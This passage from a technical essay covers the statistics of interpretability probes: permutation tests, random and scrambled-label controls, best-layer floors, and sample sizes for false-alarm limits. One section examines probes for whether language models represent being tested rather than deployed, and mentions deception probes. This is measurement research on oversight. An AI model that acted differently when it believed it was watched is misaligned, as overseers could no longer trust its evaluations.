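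In the stripes example, suppose the shuffled vectors' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 around 0.5. About 84 per cent of them lie at least 0.03 away from 0.5, so the p-value is about 0.84. Using 50,000 shuffles instead of 500 would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't push it towards zero. To get a smaller p-value, the researcher needs a stronger effect or more photographs.

Pfau and colleagues tried the tests on seemingly unrelated pairs of concept and class, such as textures for great white sharks and colours for aprons. The t-test on TCAV scores was significant every time. Their own method gave significant results in 13 per cent of the shark tests and 5 per cent of the apron tests, and in none after they corrected for the number of tests.

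Their method also uses a different score, which measures whether an actual step along the vector raises the probability of the class, rather than measuring a rate of change. They varied the test and the score separately on the sharks, and the table gives the percentage of results that were significant before correction.

| Test | Their score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 13 | 60 |
| Comparison with random noise vectors | 40 | 80 |
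| t-test | 93 | 100 |

The permutation test does better than the others with either score, but it isn't enough on its own to make the TCAV score reliable. All the percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests three textures at five layers, so 13 per cent would be two of the 15 tests. It is also unknown whether the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Using an untrained network would settle that question, but Pfau and colleagues note that concept vectors are often less accurate in untrained networks, so the result might not apply to trained ones.

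Tests of this kind don't show that a vector is specific to its concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" overlapped, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", which has nothing to do with colour. They think the network probably didn't use redness, because it classified every striped triangle correctly. But because everything red in these pictures is a triangle, the network could have used redness as extra evidence without making mistakes. The high score doesn't show whether redness or triangularity affects the network's classifications.

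The choice of negative examples also affects what the vector measures. Nicolson and colleagues' vectors for medical features of skin lesions were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the negative examples were random images, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when they were images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. Vectors for likely confounds, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 per cent.

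### How stable the scores are

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) worked out how much these scores depend on the random examples. They proved that, when the concept examples are fixed, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Experiments with images, tables, text, and combined text and images agreed with this.

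However, the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as the number of random examples, *N*, grows, because some photographs have a sensitivity so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging several runs of modest size to get a stable score, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. They recommend a difference in means with as many random examples as possible for a stable vector. Neither recommendation solves the problem of a small concept set. The vector converges as *N* grows, but its limit still depends on which 30 photographs of stripes the researcher used.

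Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object to dividing the examples among several runs. They treat the concept examples as random too, and model the sensitivity of one photograph as a true value μ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√*N*. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the chance of a positive sign is

Φ(√*N* μ/σ)

If μ is 0, the sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, however large *N* becomes. If μ/σ is 0.1, 400 examples give a positive sign with probability 0.98. Dividing them into four runs of 100 lowers this probability to 0.84 for each run, so the averaged score moves towards neutral only because each run has less data.

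Schnoor and colleagues instead build one vector from all the examples and give each photograph a soft vote, Φ(*S*/τ), where τ is the estimated standard deviation of its sensitivity, *S*. A sensitivity of 0 counts as 0.5, and one of 2τ counts as 0.98. If τ includes the variation due to the concept examples, a small concept set pulls the votes towards 0.5, which reflects the uncertainty better than a tiny p-value does. Soft votes can't remove a confound, though. In a test on bird photographs, vectors built from pooled examples of an attribute sometimes gave quite different results from vectors that weighted the species equally, because some species have the attribute more often than others.

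### Noise vectors and scrambled labels

Random directions serve as a baseline for language-model probes too, but researchers produce them in several ways, and the resulting floors differ.

The simplest random direction is a Gaussian noise vector, whose numbers are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. Because it is equally likely to point in any direction, it captures on average only 1/*d* of the activations' variance in a space with *d* dimensions. Learned directions usually capture more. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), a learned direction captured 1.63 to 4.82 per cent of the variance, while noise vectors averaged 0.049 to 0.259 per cent. Removing a noise vector therefore changes the activations much less than removing the learned direction, so if removing the learned direction does more damage, the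 reason may be only that it captured more variance.

A fairer control uses noise with the same covariance as the activations, so it favours the directions in which they vary most. *SteerCheck* (2026) includes a related control that mixes the eight main components of the activations at random. *Refit the Probe* accepts only random directions whose variance is within 20 per cent of the probe direction's. Removing the probe direction did more damage than removing any of 200 such controls, so high variance alone doesn't explain the effect.

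Matching random directions to the activations' covariance can raise or lower the baseline AUROC. Suppose an activation has 100 independent numbers, the first with a standard deviation of 10 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes of text differ in the average of only one number, either by 10 in the first or by 2 in one of the others. Since a random direction's sign is arbitrary, a researcher reverses any direction that scores below 0.5. The average AUROCs are then roughly as follows:

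| Where the classes differ | AUROC of that number | Gaussian noise | Covariance-matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| One of the others | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Covariance-matched noise lies mostly along the first number. It therefore separates the classes nearly as well as the best direction when they differ in that number, but performs close to chance when they differ in the others.

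A content-free direction comes from the data instead of a random-number generator, because the researcher scrambles only the labels. If the recipe averages the differences between pairs of activations *aᵢ* and *bᵢ*, the scrambled version gives each pair a random sign:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ *sᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), with each *sᵢ* equal to +1 or −1

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses both kinds of control and explains how they differ. Covariance-matched noise tests whether any direction typical of the activations would have the effect. Scrambled labels test whether the fitting procedure would produce the effect without the concept.

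*SteerCheck* warns that scrambling can leave some of the concept in the control direction. Suppose all ten pairs differ by the same vector δ, and the random signs are six plus and four minus. The signed differences then average to 0.2δ, which is shorter than the real direction but points the same way. AUROC doesn't depend on length, so the control scores exactly as well as the real direction. In general, if the pair differences have similar lengths, a scrambled direction overlaps with the real one about as much as a single pair's difference does. Researchers should check this overlap before they use the control, because a high control score may come from the concept they are testing for.

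### The floor for the best layer

An AUROC of 0.5 is the chance baseline for one direction at one layer chosen beforehand. Researchers often try every layer and report the best result, which raises the reported score even for a meaningless direction.

Suppose the AUROC of a meaningless direction varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.03 at each layer, and the researcher ignores the sign of the deviation, so that 0.48 counts as 0.52. With one layer, the median result is 0.52. If the researcher picks the best of 28 independent layers, the median rises to 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 28 layers may amount to only ten independent tries, for which the median is about 0.55.

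The remedy is to put the control through the same selection. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) compares the largest difference among many features with the largest differences that arise under random labels. The equivalent for layers is to find the best layer for each random direction separately, then compare the real direction's maximum with those maxima.

The floor can be well above 0.5 even without a choice of layer. In his study of evaluation-awareness probes, Noël found that a random direction at a single layer had an average AUROC of 0.599 on the usual test set. To explain this, let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ their covariance. A random direction captures on average |δ|²/*d* of the squared difference and tr(Σ)/*d* of the variance, where tr(Σ) is the total variance. The number of dimensions cancels, which gives

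*d*′² ≈ |δ|²/tr(Σ) and AUROC = Φ(*d*′/√2)

where *d*′ is the gap between the classes in standard deviations. The formula predicts an average of 0.570, which corresponds to a |δ|² of about 6 per cent of the total variance. That is enough for an arbitrary direction to pick up part of the difference. The formula explains only the rough size of the effect, since the ratio varied eightfold between models while the observed AUROC stayed between 0.593 and 0.605.

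### Thirty-six wordings and four models

Noël's study combines these controls with a test of how much the wording of the prompts matters. Earlier researchers had scored difference-in-means directions for evaluation awareness and compared the scores across models of different sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the score rises with size across 15 models, while Manek (2026) found that it falls with size across 11.

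Noël paired each of his six announcements of a test with each of his six descriptions of ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model. He scored them on the 400-prompt test set from the earlier studies. The prompts labelled "testing" are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and those labelled "deployment" are real user requests. Each direction's score is the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer.

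The table shows three of the 36 directions in four sizes of Qwen2.5, with the scores converted to AUROCs. All three use the same announcement, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team, and differ only in their description of ordinary use.

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.670 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.717 | +0.94 |
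| A model answering requests from an app | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.747 | 0.630 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.742 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.688 | −0.82 |

A researcher who picked the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who picked the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 directions, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and 21 were positive and 15 negative. Both published correlations fall within this range, so their disagreement may come from the choice of prompts.

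Correlations over four points are unstable, so some changes of sign are expected by chance. Noël calculates that if the slopes were pure noise, there would be an 83 per cent chance of finding both signs under each of the six announcements. He therefore split the test prompts in half and computed the slopes separately for each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after adjusting for the halved number of prompts. The slope thus depends systematically on the wording for these four models, though splitting the prompts can't show whether a fifth model would fit the pattern. Repeating the experiment again produced correlations of both signs across six sizes of Qwen3 (−0.62 to almost +1) and four of OLMo-2 (−0.84 to almost +1).

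The directions differ, as do the scores. Only 27 per cent of the variance among the directions was common to all wordings, while 40 per cent depended on whether the wording announced a test and 32 per cent on whether it described ordinary use.

### The model's share of the variance

Noël used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, to measure how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the wording, the test prompts and their combinations. The model accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. Much of the rest came from the combination of model and wording, which means different wordings rank the models differently.

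The reliability of a comparison between models, based on *k* wordings and *n* blocks of test prompts, is

σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝓌/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/*kn*)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘ𝓌 the variance from the combination of model and wording, σ²ₘᵢ the variance from the combination of model and test prompts, and σ²ᵣ the remaining variance. A value of 1 means the comparison would come out the same with other wordings and prompts.

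With one wording, which is the usual practice, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that σ²ₘ𝓌 is about 46 times σ²ₘ. Unlimited wordings, with the same number of prompts, would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.80, a common target, if the four models really differed as much as their published scores do. They probably differ less, because the published scores span 0.102 but the models' averages over the 36 wordings span only 0.023.

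Small technical choices also affect the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions. They differed in which layers counted, which tokens were averaged, and whether lines ended with the Windows or Unix newline character. When he included these versions in the analysis, the choice of version was the largest single source of variance, at 27.5 per cent.

### Content-free directions and word counts

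For the content-free control, Noël used Manek's released material, a direction averaged over 204 questions that each appear twice with the answer letter swapped. He gave each question a random sign, found the best layer for the resulting direction, and repeated this 200 times. The released code had two prompt layouts and no record of which produced the published scores, so he tried both on all four models.

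In each of these eight comparisons, the average score of the content-free directions was between 70 and 116 per cent of the published score, with both measured as distance from 0.5. Noël counted a published score as clear of the floor if it was at least two standard deviations above it. One model passed with the first layout, two others passed with the second, and none passed with both. For the smallest model, the published AUROC was 0.711 and the floor was 0.648 or 0.706, depending on the layout. Only the 7B model scored below the floor, with a published AUROC of 0.690 against floors of 0.720 and 0.703.

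Leftover signal probably doesn't explain these high floors. A single question's difference had a cosine of only 0.138 with Manek's full direction, so the scrambled directions should overlap little with it. But with Noël's own wordings, a single task reproduces the full direction at a cosine of 0.9925, so random signs within those pairs would return almost the original direction, and no real score could exceed the resulting floor.

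The result shows only that these scores are weak evidence for a representation of being tested. If a content-free direction reaches 70 per cent of a probe's score, it doesn't follow that 70 per cent of the probe's signal is spurious, because the two directions may pick up different properties of the prompts. A model that scores below the floor may still be aware of being tested. For the smallest model, the floor's standard deviation was about 0.03, so a real effect of that size could easily go unnoticed.

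The likely reason is that the two classes of test prompt look very different. A classifier that used only counts of 725 words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993 on prompts it had not seen, compared with 0.515 for shuffled labels and 0.595 for prompt length alone. Words like "choice" and "would" were associated with tests, and "write" and "message" with ordinary use. This is the same confound between format and context that Devbunova found by rewriting chat requests as test questions. Noël doesn't claim that word counts work better than the probe, because his classifier was trained on the test set's own labels, while the probe's direction came from other prompts. Averaged word vectors were a fairer comparison for the pain direction because they went through the same procedure.

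The problem may extend beyond evaluation awareness. Noël repeated the content-free comparison for refusal, using harmful and harmless instructions. Across both concepts, the real directions exceeded the control by two standard deviations in only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept. Word counts again reached an AUROC of 0.993. But the AUROCs for refusal were close to 1, which left the real directions little room to exceed the control.

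Subtracting the floor doesn't fix the comparison between models either. When Noël subtracted it for seven models, the model's share of the variance rose from 4.6 to 23.8 per cent, but two of the four Qwen2.5 models scored below the floor on average. So the corrected score was a more reliable measure of how far a direction falls short of a meaningless one.

### The claim that survives, and the limits of the study

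Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that the score rises with model size held up under the only correction Noël could apply, which was to subtract the advantage from choosing the best layer. That advantage was about 30 per cent of a typical score but hardly varied with size, so subtracting it lowered the correlation from +0.600 to +0.561. A content-free control would have required the original prompts and new runs on models with up to 70 billion parameters. Nobody has repeated the 15-model comparison with other wordings, so Noël's main objection also remains unanswered.

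The position of the single best layer is too imprecise a measurement to support Manek's claim that it shifts in depth with model size. Performance is nearly the same over many layers, so which one scores highest is a matter of chance. When Noël resampled the test prompts, the best layer moved across 26 per cent of the network in the median case and up to 83 per cent. The depth may still shift with size.

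Noël's figure of 0.8 per cent for the model's share of the variance comes from four models of one family. The share was 3.2 per cent in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2. In all three families, the combination of model and wording accounted for more variance than the model alone, so that finding is more reliable than any one percentage. The model's share also depends on how varied the 36 wordings are, and Noël wrote them himself rather than sampling other researchers' prompts. A narrower set would probably have given the model a larger share, though the two published correlations suggest that researchers' actual wordings vary considerably.

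He also reports changing his criterion during the analysis. His first rule for deciding whether the wording determines the sign of the slope required 75 per cent agreement between the halves of the test set, but agreement was only 70 per cent. He then switched to a rule that considered only the steepest slopes, which reversed the verdict. In the final version, he drops that rule and relies on the correlation between the slopes, which is 0.87, above the 0.7 threshold from the original analysis.

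## What a small set of control inputs can and cannot show

Noël's main results come from four models, and each category in the pain study has only 20 sentences per version. Sets of that size can reveal a large fault in a probe, but they can easily miss a moderate one. How large a fault they can miss depends on the number of inputs, how similar the inputs are, and how many comparisons the researcher makes.

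Suppose a probe flags messages that threaten their reader, such as "Pay by Friday or I'll break your windows". Promises such as "Finish by six and I'll buy you dinner" are a matched control for it, because they also state what the writer will do but involve no harm.

### No false alarms in 20 inputs

Suppose the researcher tests the probe on 20 promises and it flags none of them. The observed false-positive rate is 0, but the true rate over all the promises people might write could be higher. If the true rate is π and the inputs are independent, the chance of no false positives in *n* inputs is (1 − π)ⁿ. A probe that wrongly flags 5 per cent of promises would therefore flag none of the 20 about 36 per cent of the time.

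The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a probe gives no false positives on 20 control inputs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its false-positive rate is 13.9 per cent. With 100 inputs the limit is 3.0 per cent, and a limit below 1 per cent takes 299. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for these limits for small drug trials and uses it to plan their size. Up to 31 per cent of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin permanently lose some hearing. If researchers give seven patients an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, they can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent.

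For larger samples, 3/*n* is a good approximation, and drug regulators use it as an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make such a side effect look more common than it is. The limit is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

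The usual standard error for a proportion *p*, √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], does not help here because it is 0 when *p* is 0, whether the researcher tried 20 inputs or 20,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that intervals based on it are too narrow more generally. In their simulations with 100 test questions, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which keep a sensible width even when the answers are all right or all wrong.

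The upper limit matters most when the target is rare. As in the earlier deception alarm example, suppose one message in a thousand is a real threat and the probe catches 95 per cent of threats. The table shows what a clean result on the controls guarantees if all the non-threatening messages resemble the controls.

| Controls, none flagged | Upper limit on the false-positive rate | Share of alarms that are correct at that limit |
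|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 100 | 3.0 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 299 | 1.0 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent | 49 per cent |

A perfect record on 20 controls is therefore compatible with an alarm that is wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

The formula also applies to a threshold set just above the highest of *n* control scores. The false-positive rate at that threshold can exceed π only if all *n* controls fell outside the top-scoring share π of inputs from their source. The probability of that is (1 − π)ⁿ, so 299 controls give 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of further inputs from the same source will exceed the threshold. Inputs from another source may exceed it far more often.

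Small sets are much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. If all 20 promises are flagged, the same calculation in reverse puts the true flagging rate at 86 per cent or more. Twenty recitals would have been enough to expose the fault in the deception probes that Gupta and colleagues tested, because those probes flagged nearly all the recitals.

### The precision of an AUROC

An AUROC from a few inputs is imprecise too. With 20 promises and 20 everyday messages, it summarises 400 comparisons between a promise and an everyday message. If these were independent, the standard error for a probe that doesn't distinguish the groups would be √(0.25/400), or 0.025. But they involve only 40 messages, and a single promise with an unusually high score wins most of its 20 comparisons. The correct formula, which Dowding and Haufe (2018) give in *Powerful Statistical Inference for Nested Data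 Using Sufficient Summary Statistics*, is

SE = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)]

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups. The standard error is 0.092 for 20 against 20 and 0.041 for 100 against 100. If the probe doesn't distinguish the groups at all, 95 per cent of experiments will give an AUROC between 0.32 and 0.68 with 20 inputs in each group, and between 0.42 and 0.58 with 100.

Enlarging only one group does little to reduce the standard error. With 20 promises and 200 everyday messages, it is 0.068, and with unlimited everyday messages it would still be 0.065. This matters for probes because ordinary text is easy to collect, but researchers usually have to write matched controls one by one.

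The formula holds only when the true AUROC is 0.5. Dowding and Haufe also give an approximation for other values. For two groups of 20, it yields a standard error of 0.083 at an AUROC of 0.7 and 0.051 at 0.9. At an AUROC of 1 it yields 0, even though a probe that separates 20 inputs perfectly from 20 others may well make mistakes on the next 20. The standard error of a proportion has the same flaw.

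### Sentences from one template

All these calculations assume independent inputs, but researchers often write a few templates and fill them with different words, for example "Finish the [task] by [time] and I'll buy you [gift]". If the probe responds to "and I'll", it will score every message from this template higher, so after the first few, more of them add little information about promises in general.

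The remedy in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is a clustered standard error, which allows for correlation between inputs from the same group. If every template has *m* sentences and any two sentences from one template have correlation ρ, his formula implies that *n* sentences are worth

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0, all *n* count, and with a correlation of 1, each template counts once. Ten templates of 20 sentences with a correlation of 0.5 give 200/10.5, so the 200 sentences carry the information of about 19.

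Miller measured the effect of clustering on real benchmarks. One has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages. Its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions give as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. Another has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions give as much precision as about 700 independent ones.

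The table shows the effect of different ways of writing control sentences, again with a correlation of 0.5.

| Templates | Sentences per template | Total sentences | Equivalent independent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 67 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

At this correlation, sentences generated from ten templates provide at most as much information as 20 independent sentences, however many the researcher generates. For a similar reason, Noël found that adding more wordings improves a comparison between models but adding more test prompts does not.

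For false alarms, the clustered standard error is again 0 if no input sets off the probe, and Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals are also too narrow in small samples. A simple precaution is to count templates instead of sentences. If none of 200 sentences from ten templates sets off the probe, treating the sentences as independent gives an upper limit of 1.5 per cent on the false-alarm rate. Counting ten templates gives 25.9 per cent, which is correct if sentences from one template always get the same result and too cautious otherwise. The raw scores vary even when no alarm goes off, so they can show how similar the sentences are.

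Sentences from one template should also all go in either the training data or the test data. In most of their probes, He and colleagues did this with prompts that share a noun or a pair of names.

### Treating a sample of language as the whole

Independent sentences are still only a sample. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that his colleagues were ignoring this, a mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. They would show a few dozen words to many people, find a difference between two kinds of word, and test whether it would hold for other people. They then drew conclusions about words in general without testing whether the difference would hold for other words.

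Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the mistake with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In the first, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The usual analysis supports only the first title, though most researchers would choose the second. When Westfall and colleagues also modelled the variation between stimuli in existing datasets, they found the standard analysis had inflated most test statistics by 50 to 200 per cent. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few stimuli.

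In probing, the models take the place of the participants. Suppose promises and everyday messages have the same average score in the language as a whole, and individual messages vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of 20 promises and 20 everyday messages will then typically differ by about 0.32, just because of which messages the researcher happened to write. If 25 models process the same messages and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the difference, the standard error across models is only 0.04. A chance difference of 0.32 is eight times that, so it looks highly significant and appears in nearly every model.

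The pain direction separated pain from arousal in all 25 models that Tagliabue and colleagues tested. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one model, but much weaker evidence that it would hold for other painful or exciting sentences, because every model processed the same ones.

The remedy is to treat the inputs as a random sample in the analysis, as *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* recommends for psychology experiments, or at least to calculate standard errors across sentences or templates instead of across models. This isn't necessary when the inputs include every member of the category, as with the names of the twelve months. It only partly solves the problem when one person wrote all the sentences, because they aren't a random sample of the language. The calculated uncertainty then covers only other sentences that person might have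 written, so a second writer is a useful check.

### The smallest possible p-value

A permutation test, like the one Pfau and colleagues use for concept vectors, needs no formula for the standard error. Let *b* be the number of AUROCs from *B* random shuffles of the labels that are at least as high as the real one. If the labels have no connection to the scores, the real result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 results. The p-value is therefore

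*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1)

With *B* shuffles, *p* can't be lower than 1/(*B* + 1), even if no shuffled result reaches the real one. With twenty shuffles, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Researchers often calculate *b*/*B* instead, which can be 0. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05, *b*/*B* counts as significant when *b* is 0 or 1. If there is no effect, this happens 9.5 per cent of the time (2 in 21). The error is worse when researchers run many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly 0 even if none had any effect, and no correction for the number of tests would remove them.

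Evidence can be strong even when the p-value from 20 shuffles is 0.048. When Noël tested how well word counts separate his two classes of prompt, the AUROC was more than ten standard deviations above the average of 20 shuffles. More shuffles would lower the p-value, but the conclusion is already clear.

When inputs are built from templates, the researcher should shuffle the labels of whole templates, since sentences from one template aren't independent. Five templates of threats and five of promises allow only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/252, or about 0.004, however many shuffles the researcher runs.

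### Many layers and many controls

If a researcher tests a probe at 24 layers with a significance level of 0.05 and no layer has an effect, the chance of at least one significant result is 71 per cent if the tests are independent. Tests on real layers aren't independent, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 24 layers, each p-value has to be at most 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. The lowest p-value a permutation test with *B* shuffles can give is 1/(*B* + 1), so the test needs at least 479 shuffles. With exactly 479, a single shuffled result as high as the real one makes the layer non-significant, so several thousand would be better. With five templates of each kind, no number of shuffles is enough, because the lowest possible p-value is 0.004. Six of each allow 924 assignments, which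 is enough.

He and colleagues tested 35 word categories with 20 random versions per category, too few for any single category to pass a correction for multiple comparisons. But all 35 beat their controls, whereas chance would have produced only about two successes, so the overall result still holds.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of 24 p-values with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23 and so on, and stops at the first that fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the report. The researcher can also compare the real direction's best layer with each control's best layer, as in the earlier discussion of random directions. This is a single test and needs at least 19 shuffles.

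These corrections protect against claiming an effect that isn't there. But when researchers test a control, they often hope to find no effect, and a stricter significance level makes that result more likely. For example, someone who tests promises at 24 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction makes the test easier to pass.

### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose a probe separates 20 promises from 20 everyday messages with an AUROC of 0.60. With a standard error of 0.092, this is not significantly different from 0.5 (*p* = 0.28). But the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.78, so the probe may respond to promises quite strongly. If the true AUROC were 0.65, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only about 36 per cent of the time. Dowding and Haufe write that a test that fails to reject the hypothesis of no effect permits no conclusion.

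An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher states a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless for the probe's purpose, and runs two one-sided tests. One tests against a true difference above the margin, and the other against a true difference below minus the margin. Both succeed at the 5 per cent level if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between these two limits. A small sample gives a wide interval, so it counts against the probe instead of in its favour.

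Klein used an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 in AUROC to decide which probes were as accurate as the best one. Of the 70 standard Qwen probes for praise of the service, 37 had an AUROC within 0.01 of the best after training on correlated data, but only nine passed the test. For the other 28, the data could not rule out a difference larger than 0.01. Klein treats even those nine results as descriptive, because he picked the best probe using the same test data.

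For the promises, an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60 might be acceptable. With 20 messages in each group, the 90 per cent interval around an observed AUROC of 0.5 runs from 0.35 to 0.65. This is wider than the acceptable range, so no probe could demonstrate equivalence. A probe whose scores are unaffected by promises would need about 144 independent messages in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Narrowing the acceptable range to between 0.45 and 0.55 would raise that number to about 572.

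The upper limit on false alarms works the same way. A researcher who wants to claim a rate below 1 per cent has chosen a margin of 1 per cent, and needs at least 299 control inputs with no false alarms to support the claim.

### A design for a new probe

The following design tests whether the threat probe has a false-positive rate below 1 per cent on each of five kinds of harmless message, and whether its average score is nearly the same for all five. Each template describes a different situation, and the researcher writes two messages from it.

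| Category | Example | What it shares with threats | Development templates | Test templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Pay by Friday or I'll break your windows. | | 100 | 300 |
| Everyday messages | The parcel arrived this morning. | Very little | 100 | 300 |
| Anger | I'm sick of the way you talk to me. | Hostility | 100 | 300 |
| Warnings | Walk on that ice and you'll fall through. | Harm to the reader | 100 | 300 |
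| Promises | Finish by six and I'll buy you dinner. | A statement of what the writer will do | 0 | 300 |
| Reported threats | He told the baker he'd burn down her shop. | Threatening words | 0 | 300 |

The researcher fits the probe on half of the development templates and uses the other half to choose the layer and the threshold. The researcher then tests only one probe at one layer, so the results need no correction for the number of layers. Promises and reported threats are not used in development, so they show how the probe performs on new kinds of message.

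Each category has 300 test templates because, if none of them produces an alarm, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 1.0 per cent. That limit holds even if the two messages from each template always get the same result. The second message lets the researcher measure how strongly the two results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the 600 messages give as much information as 400 independent ones.

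Before looking at any test scores, the researcher writes down three criteria:

1. The probe flags at least 80 per cent of the threats, which serve as the positive control.
2. No template in the five control categories produces an alarm.
3. For each matched control, the difference between its average score and that of everyday messages has a 90 per cent interval within ±0.10 of the gap between threats and everyday messages. The standard error allows for clustering by template.

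A set of this size can meet the third criterion. Suppose scores within a category have a standard deviation of 0.4 of the gap. With 400 effective messages per category, the 90 per cent interval extends 0.05 of the gap to either side of the observed difference, so an observed difference of up to 0.05 passes. With 20 messages per category, the interval would extend 0.21 to either side, and even an observed difference of 0 would fail.

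The probe must pass in every category, so the significance level needs no correction for testing several categories. A probe with a real fault in one category can pass overall only if it passes the test for that category, and the chance of that is at most 5 per cent.

A good probe can easily fail the second criterion. If it gives a false alarm on one template in a thousand, it has a 78 per cent chance of at least one alarm among the 1,500 control templates. Allowing up to two alarms per category would reduce its chance of failing to about 12 per cent, but the researcher would need 628 templates per category to keep the limit on the false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. A researcher who can write only 60 should use 60 different situations and report the resulting limit of 4.9 per cent instead of claiming 1 per cent.

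Fixing the criteria in advance matters because a reasonable choice can look better than it is on the data that suggested it. Noël first recommended leaving out a network's first and last layers when searching for the best layer, because they behaved differently from the rest. He then predicted the direction of the rule's effect and tested it on wordings he had set aside. The estimated effect on the reliability of comparisons between models ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, so he withdrew the recommendation.

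If the threat probe fails on promises, the researcher can add promises to the training data and retrain it. The 300 test templates for promises have then influenced the probe, so the new version needs to be tested on new templates, and preferably on another kind of message that it has never been trained or tested on.
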